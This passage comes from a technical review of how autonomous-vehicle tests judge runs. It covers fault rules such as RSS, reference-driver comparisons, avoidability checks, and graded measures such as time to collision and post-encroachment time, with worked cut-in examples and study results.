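The actual gap is 20 m, about a third of that. An oracle that only checked the distance would record a violation at time zero, before the ego vehicle had done anything. Under RSS, the other car is to blame for this breach because it created the short gap by cutting in.

The ego vehicle must still respond properly by braking at 4 m/s² or more once its response time is over, until the gap is safe again. In the run described earlier, it braked at 6 m/s² after 0.5 s, so it met this requirement at first. But it stopped braking when the speeds matched and then followed 6.67 m behind. The formula requires about 14 m when both cars are travelling at 10 m/s. Responsibility for the danger shifted to the ego vehicle because it settled into a gap less than half that size.

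A vehicle can also crash without being at fault under RSS. Suppose the ego vehicle uses all the leeway in the formula, accelerating at 2 m/s² for half a second and then braking at only 4 m/s². It would need 20.4 m to match the other car's speed, so it would hit that car at about 1.7 m/s. It would have complied with the formula, even though slightly harder braking would have prevented the collision.

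The verdicts depend heavily on the chosen values. If the ego vehicle guarantees braking of 8 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², the safe distance falls from 59 m to 32 m, so a cut-in at 40 m becomes acceptable. Under the original values, the car cutting in at 40 m would be to blame for any crash that followed a proper response by the ego vehicle.

### Comparing the vehicle with a reference driver

Many researchers ask whether a good driver would have avoided the collision, regardless of who was at fault. UN regulations use a similar standard, the "competent and careful" driver. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) calls a collision preventable if a skilled and attentive human driver could have avoided it.

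To apply this test, the simulator repeats the run with the same background traffic but replaces the driving system with a model of the driver. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, express the rule as

$$\text{attributable} \iff C(\xi_{\text{system}}) = 1 \;\text{ and }\; C(\xi_{\text{reference}}) = 0,$$

where $\xi$ is a run and $C$ is 1 if the run contains a collision and 0 if it does not. The collision counts against the vehicle only if the system crashed and the reference driver did not.

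The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) has published a model of such a driver, which Tran, Riviere and colleagues describe in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*. In a cut-in, the driver recognises the risk once the other car has moved 0.375 m sideways. They then need 0.4 s to judge the danger and 0.75 s to start braking. Braking builds up over 0.6 s to a maximum of 7.6 m/s².

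If this driver recognises the risk at time zero of the cut-in, the gap shrinks by 11.5 m before the brakes come on, by another 5.5 m while braking builds up, and by a further 3.9 m before the speeds match. The total is 21 m, so the careful driver hits the other car at just under 4 m/s. The driving system in the earlier run avoided a collision in the same situation.

If a less capable driving system had crashed, this comparison would not have counted the crash against it, even though a computer can easily do what the system failed to do. But if a careful driver had noticed the sideways movement a tenth of a second earlier, that driver would have narrowly avoided the collision, and the same crash would have counted against the system.

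Reference drivers can therefore disagree about which collisions were avoidable. Xiao and colleagues compared four test generators using three references: the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM), which brakes harder when the danger is greater; the Japanese careful driver; and a driver who follows RSS. The table gives the share of each generator's collisions that each reference driver would have avoided. CARS is the team's own generator.

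| Generator | FSM | Japanese driver | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARS | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% |
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% |

CARS ranks first and STRIVE last under every reference driver, but the verdicts on individual collisions are less stable. All three drivers would have avoided 73.8% of the CARS collisions, and none would have avoided 2.2%. For the remaining 24%, the verdict depends on which driver the testers choose.

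All three models can only brake. In the FSM test, the reference driver follows the path that the driving system took and changes only the speed, so it cannot undo a bad steering decision or swerve to avoid a collision. This may help explain why the FSM avoided only 57.5% of the CARS collisions at roundabouts, where vehicles often meet from the side.

#### Waymo's method

The robotaxi company Waymo uses a reference driver that can also swerve. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of urgent conflicts that another road user starts, such as a pedestrian jumping from the back of a double-parked delivery truck. The reference driver, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), is sober and always looking at the danger, which no human driver manages all the time.

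Waymo fitted NIEON's response times to data on human drivers. NIEON reacts faster if a danger becomes obvious quickly and more slowly if it develops gradually. The simulator tries three responses for NIEON (braking only, swerving left and swerving right) and keeps the best result. This makes the standard stricter, because a human would have to pick one without knowing the outcome. Waymo also sets shorter response times in tests with pedestrians and cyclists than in tests with vehicles.

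Waymo sorts the scenarios into "safety groups" by the type of conflict and the other road user involved. In each group, its system must have no more collisions than NIEON and no more events likely to cause serious injury, so good results with cars cannot make up for poor results with cyclists. Waymo does not require the system to beat NIEON in every scenario, which Kusano and colleagues consider impractical. Unavoidable collisions need not be discarded, because they appear in the totals for both the system and NIEON.

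The collision count leaves out impacts to only the rear of the vehicle and impacts while it is standing still. The count of serious injuries includes both. Neither count covers what might happen next, such as a third car hitting the vehicle after it swerves into another lane.

Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 safety groups, and its system met the criterion. Waymo itself chose the scenarios, the reference driver (NIEON) and NIEON's response times, so the value of this result depends largely on whether NIEON is a demanding standard. Some evidence suggests that it is. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, NIEON prevented 84% of the serious injury risk when it replaced the driver responding to someone else's mistake.

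### Showing that a safe manoeuvre existed

A reference driver represents what people can reasonably expect. Testers can instead count a collision against the vehicle if any physically possible manoeuvre would have prevented it.

Li and colleagues do this by calculation before the test begins. In one of their situations, the ego vehicle approaches a junction where it must give way to a car from the side. Let $x_e$ be the ego vehicle's distance from the area where the two paths cross, $v_e$ its speed, and $B(v_e)$ the distance it needs to stop. It can wait safely if

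$$B(v_e) \le x_e.$$

It can cross first if the other car is far enough away. If $T$ is the time the ego vehicle needs to clear the crossing and $v_{\max}$ is the speed limit for the other car, that car's distance $x_a$ must satisfy

$$x_a \ge v_{\max}\,T.$$

For example, if clearing the crossing takes 4 s and the speed limit is 15 m/s, the other car must be at least 60 m away. The ego vehicle also needs room to stop behind any vehicle on the far side. If the test case satisfies the first condition, waiting is always safe, so a crash cannot be blamed on the test. Li and colleagues measure each vehicle's braking and acceleration beforehand and have used the method on eight driving systems.

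Tran and colleagues use simulation to map the boundary between avoidable and unavoidable collisions. They study two situations in which an oncoming car enters the ego vehicle's side of the road, either by making a U-turn or by swerving around an obstacle. For each combination of speeds and distances, they simulate JAMA's careful driver, who only brakes. In one version of the U-turn, with the ego vehicle travelling at 20 km/h and the oncoming car at 10 km/h, the driver crashes if the turn begins 15 m away but not if it begins 16 m away.

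If the driver avoids the crash, a safe manoeuvre existed within the simulation, but if the driver crashes, steering might still have worked. The method can therefore treat some avoidable collisions as unavoidable, but it should rarely count an unavoidable one against the vehicle.

Tran and colleagues then tested the open-source driving system Autoware, a version of Autoware with an emergency brake, and six end-to-end systems, using only scenarios in which a collision was just barely avoidable. The systems crashed in 176 of 426 runs, but every scenario had at least one run without a collision. In the swerve tests at 14 km/h, one end-to-end system, LAV, avoided a collision in all 18 of its runs, while the other five crashed in 89 of 90.

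When the oncoming car swerved at 15 km/h and Autoware drove at 20 to 40 km/h, Autoware crashed in all 27 runs. With an added emergency-braking rule, which braked hard whenever a collision was less than two seconds away, it crashed in 3 of 27. This is even more direct evidence that the vehicle could have avoided most of those crashes, because its perception software was unchanged.

Comparing driving systems can show when a violation has been excused too readily. On one set of leaderboard routes, MILE had 55 collisions in 116 encounters with a pedestrian or cyclist who crossed its path, while InterFuser had 4 collisions in the same type of encounter and Transfuser had 2. Li and colleagues point out that such collisions are hard to avoid completely, because the simulated pedestrians keep walking and can run into the side of the car. The encounters also differed, because each system arrived at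 its own speed and position. Even so, most of MILE's collisions were probably avoidable.

Some tests of avoidability are much cruder. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) calls a collision avoidable if, at some moment shortly before impact, the vehicle had at least 5 m of space to the side or more space ahead than

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2 \times 6.5} + 1.5.$$

At 20 m/s this stopping distance is 32 m. The distance test alone would therefore class a crash in the 20 m cut-in as unavoidable, although braking was enough to prevent one in the earlier run. This is because the formula ignores the other car's forward motion. The condition about space to the side can produce the opposite error, classing a crash as avoidable because there is 5 m of free road, even when the car has no time to steer into it.

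The share of avoidable collisions also depends on which system drives the ego vehicle, so it does not measure the quality of the collision generator alone. In one set-up, 40% of the collisions that *Teach-to-Crash* generated were avoidable when CARLA's built-in autopilot drove, and 84% when a learned system did.

Whether a crash counts against the ego vehicle can depend on which of the four filters applies, as these invented cases show. "Yes" means that it counts. The reference driver is JAMA's, and in the cut-in it reacts from time zero.

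| What happened | Others broke no rule | At-fault rule | Reference driver | Safe manoeuvre existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car runs into the ego vehicle as it waits at a red light | No | No | No | No |
| A car cuts in illegally 18 m ahead, and the ego vehicle reacts late and hits it | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The ego vehicle brakes hard for no reason, and a tailgating car hits it | No | No | Yes | Yes |
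| A car runs a red light in plain view, and the ego vehicle drives into its side | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Should the vehicle have expected bad driving?

Critics of strict filters object that safe driving includes allowing for other people's mistakes. A good driver who sees a car stuck behind a slow lorry in the next lane expects the car to pull out, and slows down before it does. A filter that discards the run because the car pulled out illegally also discards the evidence that the driving system failed to slow down in time. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) accepts the general point that a driving system should, "within reason", be able to avoid or soften crashes that others cause.

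Comparison with a reference driver does not automatically settle which violations count against the vehicle, because the result can depend on when the reference driver takes over. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 50 km/h along a street lined with parked cars when a child steps out 15 m ahead. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking of 6 m/s², it needs 23 m to stop. A reference driver who takes over at that moment, at 50 km/h, also hits the child, so the collision counts as unavoidable. A reference driver who had taken over ten seconds earlier might well have slowed to 30 km/h on seeing the parked cars. The stopping distance would then have been only 10 m, so the collision would count against the system.

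Supporters of filters reply that vehicles cannot allow for some kinds of behaviour. Lu and colleagues agree that a vehicle should cope with rule-breakers, but not with cars that appear in unreasonable places or change speed in extreme ways. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) describes one cluster of unavoidable collisions in which a simulated car left its course and drove straight at the ego vehicle. A vehicle that slowed down enough to survive every such collision could hardly drive. Trying to fix these "failures" could also make the car too cautious in ordinary traffic.

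This reply justifies excluding impossible tests, but not every test in which somebody else was at fault. Fault matters for deciding who should pay for the damage, but avoidability is the better criterion for safety, provided that the reference driver takes over early enough to choose its own speed and position. RSS similarly has rules about blame, but also requires a car to avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another.

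Even an unavoidable collision can show how well a vehicle responds, because braking may turn a fatal impact into a minor one. Waymo's separate count of serious injuries partly reflects this difference in severity.

### Passing by luck

The opposite error is *false acceptance*, in which a vehicle passes a test despite driving badly. Li and colleagues give the example of a car that approaches a green light and can cross without changing speed. A driving system that cannot detect traffic lights would pass this test, as would a careful one.

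InterFuser and MILE had fairly high success rates in tests at junctions with traffic lights, but when Li and colleagues looked more closely, they found that both systems drove on whatever the colour of the light. MILE crossed on red both from a standstill and when already moving.

The cut-in can be just as undemanding. If the other car pulls in 60 m ahead at 19 m/s, the ego vehicle closes the gap by only 1 m per second. A system that never detects the car will still be 30 m behind it after a 30-second run, so an oracle that checks only for collisions will return "pass".

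Li and colleagues therefore recommend test cases that force the vehicle to change its behaviour, and that it passes only by making the right change. At the junction, the light could turn red while the ego vehicle still has room to stop. In the cut-in, the other car could be so close that the ego vehicle will hit it unless it brakes. A simple check would be to run the test once with no driver input. If that run also passes, a pass does not show that the vehicle drove well.

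A test suite made up only of difficult tests can also miss violations. The critical tests in *A Comprehensive Evaluation* concentrate on tight gaps and awkward timing, and on their own they did not expose the red-light problem, because stopping at a light that has been red for a while is easy. The problem showed up on the leaderboard's long, mostly ordinary routes, where MILE ran 1.71 red lights per kilometre on one set.

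## Graded measures of how close a run came to harm

Graded measures give a number for how close a run came to harm, whereas a yes-or-no verdict treats a narrow escape like a comfortable pass. In the cut-in, an oracle that checks only for collisions passes both a run with 17 cm to spare and one with 6.67 m. Traffic researchers call graded measures *surrogate safety measures* because they stand in for crashes, which are too rare to count directly. People who test self-driving vehicles often call them *criticality metrics*. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 35 of them. The basic ones measure distance, time, braking effort or the speed of an impact.

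### Minimum distance and time to collision

The *minimum distance* is the smallest gap between the ego vehicle and any other object during the run. If $E_i$ and $O_i^k$ are again the areas that the ego vehicle and object $k$ cover at step $i$, then

$$d_{\min} = \min_{i,\,k}\; \operatorname{dist}(E_i, O_i^k).$$

This doesn't require predicting what anyone will do next. But like a fixed distance limit, it ignores speed. It also ignores direction, even though cars in neighbouring lanes routinely pass safely within a metre or two of each other.

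*Time to collision* (TTC) takes speed into account. It is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and course. For an ego vehicle at speed $v_e$ behind another car at speed $v_o$, with a gap $d$ between them,

$$\text{TTC} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{d}{v_e - v_o} & \text{if } v_e > v_o, \\[1.5ex] \infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

At the start of the cut-in, the gap is 20 m and the closing speed is 10 m/s, so the time to collision (TTC) is 2 s. Testers usually report the smallest TTC in a run.

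TTC's best-known failure comes from its assumption of constant speed. If two cars travel at 30 m/s with 2 m between them, the closing speed is zero and TTC is infinite, the safest possible value, although light braking by the front car could cause a crash. The cut-in run ends in a milder version of this. The ego vehicle follows at 10 m/s with a gap of 6.67 m, which is less than half the RSS distance, yet TTC is infinite.

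The *time headway*, which is the gap divided by the ego vehicle's own speed, does reveal the problem. Here it is 0.67 s, and German traffic law treats a headway below 0.9 s as dangerous, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

TTC is also less useful where paths cross. Westhofen and colleagues note that TTC is infinite in many junction scenes if the calculation treats vehicles as points, because two points rarely reach the same spot at exactly the same time. Two-dimensional versions divide the distance between the vehicles' outlines, measured along the direction of relative motion, by the relative speed. But even these give infinity if one car will clear the crossing a tenth of a second before the other arrives.

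Pedestrians are even harder to assess, because they can stop or turn at any moment. Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues tested time-to-collision (TTC) on synthetic accident data in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026). Of the pedestrians that TTC flagged, 99% were critical, but it flagged only 3% of the critical ones. The 3% figure is partly due to the labels. One of the two labelling methods counted pedestrians as critical if they could have reached the car's path by walking in any direction, whereas TTC depends only on their current direction.

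### Post-encroachment time

For crossing paths, testers often use *post-encroachment time* (PET). It applies to a patch of road that both road users pass through, such as the middle of a junction, and measures the time between the first one leaving the patch and the second one entering it:

$$\text{PET} = t_{\text{entry}}(\text{second}) - t_{\text{exit}}(\text{first}).$$

If the ego vehicle clears the patch of road where two paths cross at 8.0 s and a cyclist enters it at 9.2 s, the post-encroachment time (PET) is 1.2 s. Both times come from the log. PET doesn't account for speed, so 1.2 s between two cars counts the same at walking pace as at 80 km/h. PET can also be high in an emergency. If a car brakes violently, stops just short of the patch, waits five seconds and then crosses, PET is more than 5 s. In a cut-in, the two cars end up sharing a lane, so there is no clear crossing patch,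 and Liu and colleagues use other measures instead.

Some tools predict PET while the road users are still approaching, which again requires guessing their paths. *PRISA* (2026), a system that monitors junctions with lidar, sometimes predicts very low values when there is little danger. This can happen when its software extends a vehicle's path straight through the junction, or predicts a turn that overlaps with stopped cars.

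The PET limits vary too. Liu and colleagues found sources that treat a PET below 1 s as a serious conflict, others that use 1.5 s, and a widely known analysis program with a default of 5 s. *PRISA* cites US guidance that an interaction with a PET above 2.5 s is free of conflict. The cyclist's PET of 1.2 s is above only the lowest of these limits.

### Required deceleration and impact speed

*Required deceleration* is the constant braking that would just prevent a collision. If the car in front keeps its speed, it is

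$$b_{\text{req}} = \frac{(v_e - v_o)^2}{2d}.$$

At the start of the cut-in, the required deceleration is 10² / (2 × 20) = 2.5 m/s², which is moderate braking. The formula assumes that the ego vehicle brakes at once. After half a second of reaction time, the gap is 15 m and the required deceleration has risen to 3.3 m/s². If the other car were also braking at 2 m/s², the starting figure would be 4.5 m/s². Required deceleration is zero when one car follows another closely at the same speed, so, like TTC, it makes close following look harmless.

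How easily a car can brake at 2.5 m/s² depends on the road. The *brake threat number* is the required deceleration divided by the greatest deceleration available, and at 1 or more, braking can no longer prevent the crash. The cut-in starts with a brake threat number of 0.31 on a dry road that allows 8 m/s², and 1.25 on ice that allows 2 m/s².

Required deceleration can also be used to grade a test's difficulty before it is run. Liu and colleagues compare the deceleration each test case requires with the braking of human drivers in recorded traffic. They leave out trivial cases and those that require more than 7.06 m/s², their limit for a dry road. In tests with a vehicle merging into a roundabout, they call a case high-risk if it requires more than 5.09 m/s².

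If a collision does happen, *impact speed* indicates how bad it was. Suppose the ego vehicle closes at speed $\Delta v$, reacts after $t_r$ and then brakes at $b$. In a cut-in that ends in a collision, the closing speed at contact is

$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{\Delta v^2 - 2b\,(d - \Delta v\, t_r)}.$$

With a starting gap of 10.5 m, this gives a closing speed at impact of √(100 − 12 × 5.5) = 5.8 m/s, compared with 10 m/s without any braking. The danger to the occupants depends on how much their own car's speed changes, which for two cars of equal mass is about half the closing speed. In a model that Westhofen and colleagues cite, the probability of a death is roughly (Δv / 31.74 m/s)⁴, where Δv is this change in speed. By this model, the risk of a death is about 1 in 14,000 with braking and 1 in 1,600 without.

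Impact speed is zero in every run without a collision, so it cannot distinguish near-misses from uneventful drives. The harm done at a given speed also depends on who is hit. *Fractional Collisions* (Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the self-driving company Nuro, puts a collision between vehicles in the most severe band only if a vehicle's speed changes by at least 20 mph. For pedestrians and cyclists, a contact speed above 15 mph is enough.

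### Thresholds in the cut-in

The next table adds TTC and required deceleration to the log of the cut-in run, along with a row for the moment when TTC is lowest.

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | TTC (s) | Required deceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 20.00 | 10.0 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.50 | 15.00 | 10.0 | 1.50 | 3.33 |
| 0.68 | 13.33 | 8.9 | 1.49 | 3.00 |
| 1.00 | 10.75 | 7.0 | 1.54 | 2.28 |
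| 1.50 | 8.00 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.00 | 6.75 | 1.0 | 6.75 | 0.07 |
| 2.17 | 6.67 | 0.0 | ∞ | 0.00 |

The measures reach their worst values at different times. Required deceleration peaks when the ego vehicle starts to brake, time to collision (TTC) is lowest 0.18 s later, and the gap is smallest at the end, when TTC is infinite.

A run with a minimum time-to-collision (TTC) of 1.49 s passes if the limit is 1.2 s and fails if it is 1.5 s. Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025) use 1.2 s in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, while *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) gives 1.5 s as a common choice. The driving benchmark *AgentDrive* (2026) sets its limits at 0.5 s for "unsafe" and 1.0 s for a near-miss, and Gamerdinger and colleagues use 3 s.

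The choice can change a violation rate several times over. Suppose testers run the cut-in with every starting gap from 10 m to 60 m in 1 m steps, and the ego vehicle always reacts after 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s².

| What counts as a violation | Violations in 51 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 4 | 8% |
| TTC below 0.5 s | 5 | 10% |
| TTC below 1.0 s | 7 | 14% |
| TTC below 1.2 s | 8 | 16% |
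| TTC below 1.5 s | 11 | 22% |
| TTC below 3.0 s | 25 | 49% |

Chandra Shekar and Arab report 127 collisions in 1,024 simulated runs of CARLA's autopilot, but 342 violations of the 1.2 s limit on time to collision (TTC) in the same runs. These figures need some caution, since one row of the results lists a collision alongside a minimum distance of 30 m. TTC often fell below the limit without a collision when cyclists crossed at a narrow angle, so Chandra Shekar and Arab suggest adjusting the limit to the geometry of the encounter.

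With a fixed limit, tiny differences can also decide whether a run passes. The cut-in run violates the 1.5 s limit by 0.01 s, and TTC stays below the limit for only a third of a second. If the log had a row only every half second, the lowest TTC would be exactly 1.50 s and the run would pass. Westhofen and colleagues describe two measures that record more than whether TTC fell below the limit. *Time exposed TTC* is the total time that TTC is at or below the limit, and *time integrated TTC* also accounts for how far below it TTC falls. With a limit of 2 s, the exposed time in the cut-in run is 1.5 s.

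Researchers have tried to derive better limits from data. *Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety* (2025) sets a time-to-collision (TTC) limit of 1.57 s, the point at which extreme-value statistics begin to apply, and compares it with limits based on how drivers' behaviour changes as TTC falls. The two approaches partly agree, but the paper treats them as complementary because drivers don't necessarily react to a rare situation. The statistical limit is 1.10 s for a version of TTC that accounts for acceleration, so a limit for one version can't simply be applied to another.

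Liu and colleagues replace the fixed limit with a comparison for each test case. They calculate the minimum TTC if the vehicle brakes immediately and if it brakes after 1.5 s, a typical human delay. A result between the two values counts as normal. This adjusts for the difficulty of the case, though the choice of boundaries is still a convention. Jiao, in *Proactive Collision Risk Quantification in Multi-directional Traffic Interactions*, argues that no hard boundary separates conflicts from safe interactions. On that view, testers should report the distribution of values or the rates at several limits. *PRISA*, for instance, gives conflict counts for TTC limits from 0.5 s to 4.0 s.

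### The robustness value of a rule

Rules in temporal logic can produce a graded result as well. Take the rule that the gap must always exceed 5 m, or $\mathbf{G}\,(d > 5)$. At each step, the margin is the gap minus 5 m. A rule with "always" holds for the run only if it holds at the worst moment, so its *robustness value* $\rho$ is the smallest margin:

$$\rho = \min_i\,(d_i - 5).$$

In the cut-in, the robustness value is 6.67 − 5 = +1.67 m. A run satisfies the rule if the value is positive and breaks it if the value is negative, and the size of the number is the margin. Despite its name, the value describes one run, not the robustness of a driving system.

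If a rule joins two conditions with "and", both must hold, so the value is again the smaller one:

$$\rho(\varphi \land \psi) = \min\bigl(\rho(\varphi),\, \rho(\psi)\bigr).$$

For "or" and "finally", one success is enough, so the calculation takes the largest value. The red-light rule in an earlier section requires a speed below 0.5 km/h within three time steps. If the car's speed over those steps is 6, 3 and 0.2 km/h, the margins are −5.5, −2.5 and +0.3, so the rule's value is +0.3. If the car continues at 20 km/h, the value is −19.5. Conditions that are either true or false, such as whether the light is red, have no natural margin, so testers must assign them a number.

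Combining conditions measured in different units makes the robustness value hard to interpret. Suppose the rule is that the gap must always exceed 5 m and TTC must always exceed 1.2 s. In the cut-in, the margins are 1.67 m and 0.29 s. The robustness value is the smaller number, 0.29, which comes from TTC. If the gap were measured in kilometres, its margin would be 0.00167, and the value would come from the gap instead. The sign, and therefore the verdict, stays the same, but the size depends on the choice of units. This matters if a test generator uses the size to decide which runs came closest to failure.

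A simple remedy is to divide each margin by its limit, which gives 1.67 / 5 = 0.33 for the gap and 0.29 / 1.2 = 0.24 for TTC. Someone still has to decide whether exceeding a distance limit by a quarter is as good as exceeding a time limit by a quarter. Liu and colleagues avoid combining the numbers. They assign each measure to one of five bands, from "aggressive" to "ultra-conservative", and give the run the most aggressive band that any measure reaches.

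Different measures can put the same runs in very different bands. Autoware completed all 108 runs of a cut-in test without a collision. Ninety-eight of those runs were "ultra-conservative" when judged by time to collision (TTC), but only 20 were when judged by the smallest gap as a share of the starting gap. The most common band on that second measure was "normal".

### From simulated near-misses to a test track

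*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) was an early study that used robustness values to choose physical tests. It examined a right turn at a junction where a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates in the road and then walks on. The researchers varied how long the pedestrian waits before setting off (7–15 s), how far they walk before hesitating (4–7 m) and how long they hesitate (1–3 s). The driving system was Apollo 3.5, and the simulated junction was a detailed copy of one at GoMentum Station, a test site in California.

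The safety rule required the car to stay more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian at all times, so the robustness value was the minimum distance minus 2.5 m. Distance was measured between the centres of the car and the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre and its side is 0.95 m from it, so the 2.5 m limit leaves only 0.4 m between the bumper and the pedestrian's centre, but 1.55 m at the side.

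Fremont and colleagues simulated 1,294 test cases, and 2% of them broke the rule. Running them all on a track would have been impractical, because eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day to complete about 25 runs. To choose which cases to repeat, they plotted the robustness values against the three timings and saw where the failures clustered. They picked two cases that failed in simulation (F), three that passed but lay close to failures on the plot (M, for marginal), and two surrounded by other safe cases (S). They repeated these seven cases on the track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform, for a total of 23 runs.

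| Test case | Simulated minimum distance (m) | Simulated robustness value (m) | Track runs | Track runs that broke the rule | Minimum distances on the track (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | −0.27 | 4 | 2 | 2.06–6.19 |
| F2 | 1.91 | −0.59 | 4 | 3 | 1.58–3.24 |
| M1 | 4.05 | +1.55 | 2 | 0 | 7.20–7.89 |
| M2 | 4.78 | +2.28 | 5 | 0 | 3.40–14.38 |
| M3 | 5.85 | +3.35 | 3 | 1 | 1.94–6.36 |
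| S1 | 5.45 | +2.95 | 3 | 0 | 2.79–8.50 |
| S2 | 5.95 | +3.45 | 2 | 0 | 6.36–9.00 |

The car broke the rule in five of the eight track runs of cases that had failed in simulation, and it hit the dummy in one of those five. It broke the rule in one of the 15 runs of cases that had passed. Simulation was therefore a good guide to which tests were worth running.

The evidence that near-misses in simulation lead to failures on the track is weaker. One of the ten marginal runs broke the rule and none of the five "safe" runs did, a difference that could easily be chance. The violation came from M3, which had the largest robustness value of the three marginal cases, larger even than that of the "safe" case S1. M3 was classed as marginal because it was close to failing cases, so a small timing error could make it fail. One run of S1 passed by only 29 cm.

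The track runs also revealed weaknesses in the measures. In the run with the collision, the distance between the centres of the car and the pedestrian never fell below 2.06 m, while another run reached 1.58 m without a collision. A pedestrian beside the car can get much closer to its centre without contact than one in front of it. The minimum TTC in the collision run was 2.10 s, higher than in any of the other five runs that broke the rule. This is probably because the car was creeping forward, and dividing by a low speed gives a long time.

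A single distance could not have distinguished the causes of these violations, which the researchers found by replaying the data. In the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second before impact. In four of the other violations it had alternated between yielding and driving on, and in the fifth it had wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car.

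### Do near-misses predict crashes?

Graded measures are most valuable if runs with small margins can be used to estimate how often real crashes will happen. The usual tool is *extreme value theory*, a branch of statistics that uses fairly rare events to estimate the frequency of rarer ones. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. In traffic, the fairly rare events are near-misses with a low TTC, and the rarer ones are crashes, where TTC reaches zero.

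The method changes the sign of each minimum TTC, so that larger numbers mean more danger, and keeps only the values above a threshold $u$. A limit of 1.5 s, for example, becomes $u = -1.5$. It then fits a curve with a scale $\sigma$ and a shape $\xi$ to these values. The estimated probability that one of these near-misses is a crash is

$$R = \left(1 + \xi\,\frac{0 - u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

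Small errors in the fit can greatly change the estimated crash rate. With invented values of 0.3 s for the scale and −0.10 for the shape, the formula gives about 1 crash per 1,000 near-misses. Changing the shape to −0.15 lowers this to about 1 per 10,000.

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) report encouraging results in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*. They simulated an hour of traffic five times at each of five junctions in Leeds and used two-dimensional time-to-collision (TTC) to identify near-misses. One set of simulations used a standard rule-based driver model, and the other used a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. They compared the predicted crash frequencies with police records for 2021–2023.

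Predictions based on the trained model's near-misses were in line with the records. The rule-based model's near-misses gave no meaningful predictions, presumably because the researchers had not calibrated it to these junctions. Direct counts of the trained model's simulated crashes also predicted poorly. The model had learned from plenty of close encounters but very few crashes, so it simulated only the near-misses realistically. In such a simulator, collisions may be a worse guide to real danger than near-misses, even though collisions are less ambiguous.

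However, five junctions are a small sample, and crash records give only a rough estimate of each junction's crash rate. If a junction had six crashes in three years, the 95% confidence interval for its annual rate would run from about 0.7 to 4.4, so quite different predictions would all be "in line" with it. The traffic also consisted of human drivers, and their ratio of near-misses to crashes would be wrong for a self-driving vehicle that followed closely but reacted very quickly, producing many near-misses and few crashes. It would also be wrong for one that kept generous gaps but occasionally failed to detect a motorcycle, producing few near-misses before a serious crash.

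*Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) also criticises time-to-collision and similar measures because their values depend on assumptions about motion and are not calibrated against observed collisions. Roy-Singh and colleagues consider such measures inadequate on their own for estimating absolute risk, because it takes a great deal of data to show that they predict collisions. A fall in near-misses after a software update is still useful evidence of improved safety, particularly if several measures agree, but estimating how many crashes the update prevented requires much stronger assumptions.

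### Collision risk as a probability

Some recent methods estimate the probability of a collision directly. Roy-Singh and colleagues simulate a conflict between two road users many times, varying how the responding driver reacts. They assign each reaction a probability based on human data, then add up the probabilities of the reactions that end in a crash to get a *fractional collision*.

For example, suppose a human drives the ego vehicle in the cut-in and brakes at 6 m/s². They avoid the other car if they react within 1.17 s. If 50% of drivers react in 0.5 s, 35% in 1.0 s and 15% in 1.5 s, only the last group crashes, at 6.3 m/s, so the encounter counts as 0.15 of a collision. With a starting gap of 18 m, the middle group would crash too, and the figure would rise to 0.5. This measure needs no TTC limit and is easy to interpret, since 100 encounters like the first should produce about 15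 crashes. But it depends on the reaction times, which are invented here.

Roy-Singh and colleagues checked their method on 82 reconstructed scenes from SHRP2, a large American study of everyday driving. The scenes contained 17 real collisions, and the method predicted 17.15. Some errors cancelled out, so the method was less precise than this total suggests. It predicted about two collisions in the most severe category, where there had been none, and about three in the mildest, where there had been seven. The researchers had also chosen the scenes to represent a realistic mix of drivers. On a set of dashcam videos with 131 collisions and 37 near-collisions, the method predicted 78.74 collisions. The researchers attribute this underestimate partly to the high share of collisions in the set, since drivers who crashed tend to have reacted worse than average.

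Nuro then applied the method to 250,000 miles of recorded driving, replayed with a version of its own software. The software started six conflicts with a chance of a collision. Together they amounted to an expected 0.4 collisions with injuries and 1.7 with damage only. Counting only collisions might well have given zero over that distance and identified none of the six situations to investigate.

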